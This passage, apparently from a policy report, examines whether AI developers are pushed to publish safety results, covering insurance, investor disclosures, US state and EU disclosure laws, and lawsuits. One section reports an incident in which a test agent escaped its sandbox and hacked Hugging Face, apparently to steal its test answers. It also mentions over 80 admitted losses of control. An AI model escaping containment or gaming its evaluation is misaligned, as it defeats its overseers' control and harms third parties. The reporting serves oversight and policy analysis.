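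In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the first and larger batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, inside the three-week window for both batches, and the comparison models went through the same holiday. Weighting the two batches by size gives an average rise of about 12%, but with 42 models and two such different results, the true effect could be close to zero.

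Even if the 12% figure is reliable, it might not apply to companies that pay for a frontier model. Downloads are free and carry no commitment, and automated scripts can add to the total because Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files. Someone browsing the site has only the card to explain what a model does and how to run it, whereas a company negotiating with OpenAI or Anthropic can run a trial and question the sales staff. The 42 models also started with almost no documentation. Frontier developers already publish very long system cards, and they need to know how one more unflattering number would affect sales.

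The test also cannot isolate the effect of safety results, because each new card contained several kinds of information, such as installation guides. Safety was a small part of what developers wrote on Hugging Face at the time. Of the existing cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. In a later sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90%, though fewer than 20% gave details about interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs. The two samples are too different to show a trend.

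### Experiments and surveys

*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports an experiment about "lemons", the economists' term for bad products that buyers can't distinguish from good ones. In a series of decisions, participants could each time choose for themselves or delegate to an AI system from a pool of ten. The experimenters varied how many systems were lemons and how much participants learned about them. Partial information did not significantly change how often people used an AI system. Full information increased use only when lemons were common.

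Developers choose the tests and sometimes leave out a model, so their published safety results are partial information, and the first finding is discouraging for them. But the experiment measured how often people used any AI system. A developer with good results might still take customers from its rivals while total use stayed the same, and the unravelling prediction depends on such switching.

People may pay more for a guarantee. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) let participants bid for a label promising that an AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to what economic theory recommends. Participants who chose to use personalised AI were willing to overpay, although theory predicted they would pay less than the others. The paper suggests that the label may have been unusually attractive because it removed all doubt, which real certificates often cannot do. Safety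 tests cannot remove all doubt either. Customers can see from Anthropic's prompt injection figures, for example, that some attacks will get through. A data leak also hurts the person who buys the label, whereas many of the worst harms from AI would fall on people who are not customers.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents to do various tasks. People who trusted AI more had 1.52 times the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee. If half of a less trusting group would pay, about 60% of a more trusting group would. Among those who would pay something, trust was not significantly related to the amount. Trust might therefore bring a developer more customers without letting it charge each of them more. The survey did not test whether published safety results create trust, and an honest report of failures could reduce trust.

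None of the three studies had people choose between similar products with different safety records. A developer would need that comparison to estimate what it would gain by publishing its safety results.

### What corporate and government buyers ask for

Anthropic emphasises safety to attract businesses, which spend more than individuals, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In April 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). This could be because businesses pay for safety, or because they prefer Claude for writing code. Axios also quotes Matt Rogers, chief executive of the company Mill, who calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". If price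 matters that much, a good safety record probably cannot support a large price premium.

Corporate buyers can also get unpublished evidence. A large company often sends a software supplier a security questionnaire and asks for an auditor's report on the supplier's controls, which the supplier provides under a confidentiality agreement. Some AI developers also hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one. The auditor for this certificate checks that the company has procedures for finding and handling risks, but does not measure how often its models give harmful answers.

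US government buyers also ask for documents. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain at least four things when they buy language models: an acceptable-use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to send feedback. The memo implemented a presidential order about political neutrality in AI and did not require models to reach any safety score. Developers that want to sell to these agencies therefore have a reason to write a card, but little reason to include unfavourable results.

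A government may also refuse to buy for reasons that no system card would change. According to Fortune (2026), the federal government blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026 over national security concerns. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models, and Anthropic took the models offline. Anthropic's frontier AI framework had received the highest score of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues graded, but this did not prevent the blacklisting.

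### Insurers and test results

A liability insurer pays when someone successfully sues its customer, so it has a financial reason to care how safe a model is. Most insurers do not currently price this risk, so they cannot charge less to customers who manage it well. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the vast majority of the risk from AI agents is in "silent" cover, meaning older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it.

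Insurers have begun to exclude AI from coverage. Verisk, whose standard wordings many US insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, effective January 2026. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that current exclusion templates may become standard forms. These exclusions apply to careful and careless companies alike, so nobody gets a lower premium for good test results.

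Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, but they have few such records for AI, and the models change too quickly for old losses to be a good guide. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers use scores from performance evaluations as a substitute for loss data, much as cyber insurers use the results of simulated break-ins. Under their proposal, insurers would also consider whether a company had passed an audit against a recognised standard, might refuse to cover one that had not, and could require regular testing while the policy was in force. The proposal is modelled on Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity.

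These are mostly proposals, and the lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from them. Some of the advice is aimed more at businesses that deploy AI than at developers that train it. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure at the underlying model's supplier, because three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments and one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. If insurers do this, a business will have to bear the risk of a faulty model itself or get the developer to accept it by contract. The business would then have a stronger reason to ask for the developer's safety results.

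AI developers have trouble buying enough insurance. OpenAI arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks through the broker Aon, according to a Financial Times report cited by Asianet Newsable, although Semafor notes that the figure is disputed. By comparison, Anthropic's settlement with authors cost $1.5 billion. Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, told the Financial Times that the insurance industry lacked enough capacity for model providers. EconoFact adds that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to cover claims. A developer that insures itself gets no discount for publishing safety results, but it keeps the savings if safer models lead to fewer claims.

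If more cover became available, insurers could improve on the incentives that liability creates. A post on LawAI's blog compares the problem to fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, and an insurer that covers the whole street gains from all that protection. An insurer could likewise gain from safety measures at Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer, which could cause far more harm than it could pay for, but only if the cover were well above $5 billion. OpenAI's reported cover is far below that.

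Insurers also don't need results to be published, because a developer can show them to an underwriter in confidence and receive the same discount. In the worked example, a large enough premium reduction for a clean result would make testing worthwhile even if the public never saw the result. An insurer may prefer secrecy, since a published failure gives plaintiffs evidence for claims the insurer would have to pay.

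Cyber insurance provides some evidence that this preference matters. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). When hackers break into a company, a lawyer often takes charge of the response so that the investigators' work falls under the legal protection for confidential advice. The interviews showed that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and restricted who inside the company could see the findings. Some also withheld written reports from the insurer. The company could miss the chance to fix the weakness, and insurers lost information they could have used to advise other customers.

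Interviews cannot establish how often this happens, and these lawyers were responding to a break-in, when a lawsuit was already likely. AI developers do most of their testing before anyone has been hurt. The closest equivalent would be an investigation after a model contributed to a death, when a developer's lawyers would have the same reasons to limit what investigators write down.

An insurer can punish a false answer, which gives private disclosure one advantage over publication. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that its customer, International Control Services, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. A company that lied to its insurer about safety tests could likewise lose its cover when it needed it. CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems, which would help insurers check such claims. It also proposes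 a national incident database to supply the loss records that insurers lack.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. The risk section of its prospectus, in *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The length is partly a legal precaution, since adding a warning is an easy way to guard against lawsuits. Under US law, investors can sue a company whose registration statement omits an important fact, without having to prove that it meant to deceive them.

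Several of the warnings concern safety measures. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes its safeguards as "incomplete" and acknowledges that people have circumvented them. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, the company says it may discover some of a model's abilities only after releasing it, and may then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* notes that Anthropic must decide when it has tested a model enough to release it, and that the company does not guarantee it will judge correctly. Anthropic also expects that it could lose customers and revenue and face legal claims if its models are used harmfully.

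CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic doubts any single insurer, or possibly the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. This agrees with Kalinich's comments on capacity. Shareholders would bear any uninsured losses, up to the value of the company.

Anthropic also warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). The company thus sees its openness as a legal risk, but it publishes anyway. It may expect the benefits to outweigh the risk, or feel bound by its stated mission. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, so its directors have some legal room to accept a risk that an ordinary company might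 avoid.

Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the filing covers the risks AI poses to Anthropic's shareholders but not the risks to everyone else. He wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" that would explain, for example, who checks the work of AI systems and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule them. Investor pressure in general has the same limit, because investors have little reason to ask about harms that don't reduce profits, such as those for which nobody will ever sue.

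It is unknown whether investors pay more for a developer that publishes its safety results. The New Republic reports estimates of Anthropic's value between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, so the company's warnings had apparently not scared off buyers. But Anthropic also reported that its revenue grew 1,300% in a year, which would make any effect of its safety disclosures, positive or negative, very hard to detect.

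### Reputational losses

Investors react to misconduct. *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (1993), by Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott, measured how much market value companies lost on news of alleged or proven fraud, then subtracted the fines, damages and legal costs each could expect. Most of the loss remained, and the paper attributed it to reputation, meaning that customers and suppliers would now offer the company worse terms. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), by Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, studied companies that had misstated their accounts and estimated that the loss of reputation was more than 7.5 times all the legal penalties combined.

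The method counts any unexplained loss as reputational, so its estimates are too high if investors expected larger penalties than the courts eventually imposed. The result also depends on who was hurt. In 2005, Karpoff, Lott and Eric Wehrly found that companies' market value fell after environmental violations by about as much as the legal penalties, which left almost nothing for reputation. This is probably because a polluter's customers are usually not the people it harms. If AI works the same way, a developer would lose a lot of business after misleading its own users about a chatbot's safety, and much less after a stranger used its model for a cyberattack.

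*The Impact of Publicity on Corporate Offenders* (1983), by Brent Fisse and John Braithwaite, contains 17 case studies. Bad publicity usually did little lasting financial damage, but executives cared a great deal about their company's reputation and their own, and many of the companies changed their procedures afterwards. Scandal can therefore improve a company's behaviour even when its customers stay, though the study covers only companies that had already attracted bad publicity.

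Concern for its reputation gives a developer with a bad safety result reasons both to publish it and to hide it. Suppose publishing would cost the developer $30 million in lost business, and hiding the result would cost $100 million if someone exposed it later. Hiding is cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below 30%. That chance is high if the result becomes evidence in a lawsuit over a death, but it may be very low if the result concerns a flaw that nobody has noticed being exploited. When the chance is that low, the developer has a commercial incentive to stay silent.

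Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, Boston 25 News reports. A developer that publishes a bad result may therefore hurt its competitors as well as itself, and they may press it to keep quiet. Preventing an accident also protects the reputation of competitors that contributed nothing, so the developer that prevents it receives only part of the commercial benefit.

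## What disclosure laws require and what compliance protects against

Customers, insurers and investors give developers little reason to publish bad safety results, so some governments have begun to require publication. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models, and the European Union's AI Act also covers them.

The state laws grew out of the failure of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts. SB 53 put their recommendations into law a year later. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the new approach "very light-touch". New York's governor signed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety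 and Education) in December 2025 and an amendment that replaced its text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

California and New York both weakened their original bills. California dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York's original act allowed fines of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and the final amounts are $1 million and $3 million. By contrast, Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first of the three laws to require a yearly audit by an outside party, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

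### The three state laws compared

Each law applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, about five times what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The table below is based on the statutes: the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* and, for penalties, *section 22757.15*; the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). California's incident deadlines come from the committee's analysis.

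| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Public documents | Frontier AI framework; transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report and a summary of it |
| For officials only | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months; incident reports | Same | Same |
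| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or to obey another law; the developer must explain them and keep the originals for five years | Same | Same; the full audit report must be kept for as long as a model is in use, plus five years |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
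| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m for the first violation, $3m for each later one | $1m for the first violation, $3m for each later one |
| Who may sue under the law | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws amount to a national standard in practice, since a developer will offer the same model everywhere. Developers will then tend to follow the strictest version of each duty. California requires a developer's framework to describe how it "approaches" risks such as the theft of an unreleased model, while New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. New York also created an office within its financial regulator that may consider adding publication requirements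 by regulation, so the amount developers must publish there could grow without a new act.

### How much measurement becomes public

A transparency report must give the model's release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A smaller frontier developer only has to report these facts. A large one must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and list the other steps it took under its framework.

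None of the three laws requires a particular test or score. A developer could write that it had assessed whether the model helps people make biological weapons and found it to be below the company's threshold, and that would probably count as a summary of a result. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which describes one model's results as "close to" another's, is about as specific as any of the laws requires. Developers may also put the required information in a system card, but their cards generally contain far more than that, so the wish to comply explains why they publish a card but very few of the numbers in it.

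SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes many safety measurements from its disclosure requirements. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Suicides encouraged by a chatbot fall outside the definition, however many there are, because each death is a separate incident. SB 53 therefore did not require OpenAI to publish its estimate of how many users show signs of possible suicidal planning.

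Developers also have some say over when they must publish a report. The law requires one for a "substantially modified" model, but developers' own frameworks describe how they decide whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, after SB 53 took effect, without its own system card. A company in that position could argue that the stronger product is a version of a model it has already documented, and an outsider would have to study the framework to show otherwise.

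Results about models that developers use internally are not public. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal use, but legislators removed the requirement in response to opposition. Large developers now send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to them. The state's public-records law does not cover these summaries or incident reports, and New York and Illinois have similar exemptions.

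These exemptions keep the documents from journalists but not from a plaintiff in discovery. The redaction rules may help the plaintiff, because a developer that blacks out a passage must say what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the original for five years. A lawyer who reads the public version then knows that a fuller one exists and roughly what it contains.

The Illinois audit might let the public check whether the summaries are fair. From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer will have access to the unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents. The auditor will report whether the company substantially complied with the act and assess its internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. But the auditor examines compliance, so a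 developer that faithfully follows a weak framework should get a good report.

### False statements and broken promises

All three laws prohibit "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban covers voluntary statements, such as blog posts and interviews, as well as the required documents.

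A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, but its own staff have recorded several tests in which the model did so. Even if the executive who wrote the announcement believed it and never saw the tests, a court could easily find the statement unreasonable for a company that held those results. A developer that tested carefully and reported the results honestly would be protected even if its statement turned out to be wrong. The exception therefore gives developers a reason to keep good records, which partly offsets their fear of creating evidence that could be used against them.

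The ban applies only to statements, so a developer that publishes no figures does not violate it. Publishing only a favourable figure, however, can mislead. Anthropic's prompt injection rates for Haiku 5.5, for example, ranged from 0.2% in coding to 24.4% in operating a computer. A developer that published only the 0.2% as evidence that its model resists attack would give a false impression, and might break the law if the claim concerned catastrophic risk.

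A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can be fined even if it said nothing untrue, and the good-faith exception does not cover this violation. The framework's wording determines what counts as a violation, so a developer that commits to a particular test before every release is in violation if it skips the test once, while one that says it "may consider" the test can skip it every time. Stelling and colleagues found wording like "may consider" in the frameworks they graded, mostly before any of these laws applied, and the laws give developers another reason to keep it.

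The fines give developers a modest financial reason to test. In the earlier worked example, the developer began testing once not testing cost it an extra $0.6 million. A $1 million fine has that effect only if the developer thinks it has more than a 60% chance of paying the full amount. With New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation, the chance only has to be above 20%. But a fine encourages testing only if the developer has promised the test, so it gives companies a reason to keep their promises and also discourages them from making new ones. A developer can also change a promise if it publishes the new framework with a justification within 30 days.

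The best-known dispute under SB 53 so far is over whether OpenAI followed its own safety framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework required safeguards at that rating against a model deceiving its developer or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that indirect tests and its own experts' judgement indicated that the model lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive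 way to measure it.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because the answer depends on what OpenAI meant in its document and on an ability nobody can yet measure well. California's Attorney General would not say whether his office was investigating, and no penalty has become public. The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had written down a fairly specific condition, which other companies' lawyers have probably noticed.

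### The European Union

The EU AI Act's duties for companies that supply general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Every such company must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, and give useful information to businesses that build on the model. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents.

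Of all this documentation, only the training summary must go to the public. The test results are for officials, who must keep them confidential.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the requirements in detail. Developers can sign it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and, by the time they release a model, a detailed report with evaluation results and their argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. They have to publish only summarised versions, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, which leaves much to their judgement. They must report serious incidents to officials within two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm.

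The EU therefore requires developers to give regulators more safety measurements than the US does, but it promises the public less. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for information about internal deployment, and it avoids some of the problems of publication, such as helping attackers. Its weakness is that everyone else must trust the regulator to read the reports and act on them.

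Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The Commission must consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, so signing offers some protection. But the Commission does not have to treat a signatory as compliant.

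### Federal preemption and the White House accord

The federal government could override the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and IAPP describes it as putting pressure on states through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. After the order, New York completed its amendment and Illinois passed its law. In the California Department of Justice's press release *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta counted three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI and said he had opposed all of them.

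Illinois and New York have prepared for a national rule. New York's new office may let developers follow federal incident-reporting requirements instead of the state's if the federal ones are at least as strict. The Illinois provision covers the whole act, not just incident reporting, but it applies only if the federal scheme also requires equivalent independent audits.

The administration has meanwhile sought voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* quotes a description of the accord as a "statement of principles" under which the companies would adopt "robust internal controls". On December 3, the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside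 auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027.

This commitment will probably bring auditors into the companies a year before Illinois does. Unlike in Illinois, no announced term requires a company to publish what its auditor finds, and there is no fine for failing to hire one. The commitment may still have some legal force. If a company publicly promises an audit and doesn't get one, a state attorney general has grounds to argue that it deceived its customers. California has used some of OpenAI's earlier assurances about safety in this way.

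### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well an agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. The company had switched off the filters that limit such behaviour in its public products, and believed the test environment was cut off from the internet. The agent found a software flaw, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to steal the answers to its own test. A letter from 15 state attorneys general, published by the Iowa Department of Justice (2026), cites Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 hostile actions. OpenAI did not notice, and worked out that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI.

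OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, more than six months after SB 53 took effect, but it is doubtful that the law required even a confidential report. California defines a critical safety incident by four situations, and three require that death, injury or catastrophic harm has occurred. The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It is arguable whether an escape through a software flaw counts as deception, and whether a test of hacking ability is "designed to elicit" an attack on the tester's own controls. The conduct fits the kinds listed under catastrophic risk fairly well, since a model that had evaded control carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, but the damage was far below $1 billion. Late in the drafting of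 SB 53, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

If OpenAI did have to report the incident, it would have done so to the Office of Emergency Services, which anonymises and combines incidents in its own reports. The first of these is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A transparency report would not have filled the gap either, because developers have to publish one only when they release a model, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Faster deadlines such as New York's would not have helped much, because a developer cannot report an escape it has not noticed, and in this case the victim noticed first.

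The public therefore learned of the incident from Hugging Face and from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure. After reviewing its models' activity, OpenAI disclosed further cases, including unexpected interactions with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in August the company asked for a tougher version of a law it had opposed. OpenAI, quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), said its response included detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and the framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

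The California Department of Justice opened an investigation, served a subpoena, and sued OpenAI on November 16. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but otherwise answered with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew of. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

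The total number of incidents matters here because it took an official with the power to demand answers to get it, and even he says he has not received the details. OpenAI had been publishing technically detailed accounts of individual incidents, but readers could not have told from them whether they covered most incidents or a small share.

California brought the case under two older laws, and the caption does not cite SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers a whole community. The state seeks court orders, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. At that rate, 400 violations by one defendant would match SB 53's $1 million. California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person who received a misleading statement, and ChatGPT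 has hundreds of millions of users, so the older consumer law may well turn out to be a larger threat to a developer than SB 53.

The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August could not rely on such an AI law because none of them represents California, New York or Illinois. They suggested the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They also demanded that it preserve every relevant document, including internal complaints about the safety of its testing, and warned of penalties if it did not. At least eight states have separately sued OpenAI over harm its chatbot allegedly did to users, the Associated Press reports.

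### What compliance does in a lawsuit

A developer that publishes everything the three state laws require avoids their fines but gains no immunity from other claims. In New York and Illinois the duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies", so injured people keep any claims they already had. Both acts also bar private lawsuits based solely on a violation of the act. In California only the Attorney General can recover the penalty, and the sections on publication and penalties contain no defence against other suits. Some legislators have proposed granting protection in exchange for disclosure, but none of the three laws does so.

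In US law, complying with a statute is generally evidence of reasonable care but seldom a complete defence. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, takes this position on the grounds that a statute usually sets a minimum standard. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog can still be negligent.

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) shows how little protection from liability even close regulation can give. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug and it reached an artery. The Court rejected the manufacturer's argument that the Food and Drug Administration's approval of the drug's label barred her claim that the warning was too weak. The result can differ where Congress has expressly displaced state law, as it has for some medical devices.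 The agency had at least reviewed the drug's label, whereas no official approves a transparency report, and SB 53 was deliberately written without a standard for how safe a model must be. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law basically asks a company to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it. A jury that understood this would have little reason to treat compliance as proof of care.

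Compliance probably protects a developer more when the lawsuit concerns the same danger as the disclosure. If someone used a model to help make a chemical weapon, the developer could produce a framework written before the attack, its assessment under that framework, and an account of the safeguards it added. These documents would help show reasonable care. They would help more against punitive damages, because it is hard to argue that a company knowingly disregarded a risk it had assessed and tried to reduce. They would be almost irrelevant in a lawsuit brought by the family of a user who died by suicide.

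Violating a statute usually hurts a defendant more than obeying it helps. In many states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself if the law aimed to protect people like the plaintiff from that type of harm. California presumes negligence under similar conditions, but the defendant can rebut the presumption. SB 53 concerns catastrophes, so the victims of a mass attack might be able to use a breach this way, while a single injured user probably could not. A plaintiff who fails on this point can still show the jury the developer's framework and argue that the company ignored precautions it had described as necessary, though a vague framework gives the plaintiff less to quote.

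In California, a person who has lost money through an unlawful business practice can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. The state's Supreme Court has allowed such claims to rest on breaches of statutes that give individuals no right to sue, so a customer who paid for a model because of a misleading safety report could try one. The court could order the company to return the money or change its conduct, but could not award damages. Courts have not yet tested whether SB 53 blocks such claims by reserving penalties to the Attorney General.

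Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, breaking a safety rule can hurt a company's defence more than following it helps. The directive applies to products sold after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes companies strictly liable for death, injury and some other harm that a defect causes. A court must presume a defect if the plaintiff shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that harm, or if the company refuses to hand over relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose. It is not yet settled whether the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models count as safety requirements of this kind. Compliance is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect, which is hard to imagine for a duty to write reports.

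## How safety records have been used in court

An injured person can still sue a developer that has complied with regulations, so developers have to expect their safety measurements to end up in court, where lawyers can use them for several purposes.

### What a measurement can prove

Plaintiffs most often use a safety measurement to prove notice, meaning that the company knew about a danger, or should have known, before the injury. A negligence claim requires this because a company doesn't have to guard against dangers that a reasonable company would not have foreseen. Notice also matters for some strict liability claims. In California, a company is strictly liable for failing to warn only if experts knew or could have known of the risk when it sold the product. A failure rate measured before the injury is evidence of what the company knew, while one measured afterwards may prove only that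 the danger existed.

A measurement can also help prove causation. If a company changed its product and recorded what happened to users, that experiment is probably better evidence than anything a plaintiff could produce. A test score is weaker evidence. Harmful answers in 5% of tests show that a model can give them, but cannot establish that one led to a particular death.

To win punitive damages in California, a plaintiff must show malice, fraud or oppression, which includes consciously disregarding people's safety. The evidence must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than for ordinary damages. The plaintiff must also connect the misconduct to an officer, a director or a manager with real power over company policy. A bad safety result that only engineers saw is therefore less damaging than one that reached the executive who approved the release.

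In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld an award against Ford over a Pinto that caught fire when another car hit it from behind. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel system was vulnerable, and its engineers knew of repairs that cost a few dollars per car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Ford had tested the car and released it unfixed, which was the most expensive option in the earlier worked example.

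A company can cite its safety measurements as evidence of reasonable care, arguing that it looked for the danger and acted on what it found. This defence is most convincing when the tests resembled the way people used the product. Much of the argument in the leading case against an AI developer, OpenAI, is about whether its tests did.

### Raine v. OpenAI

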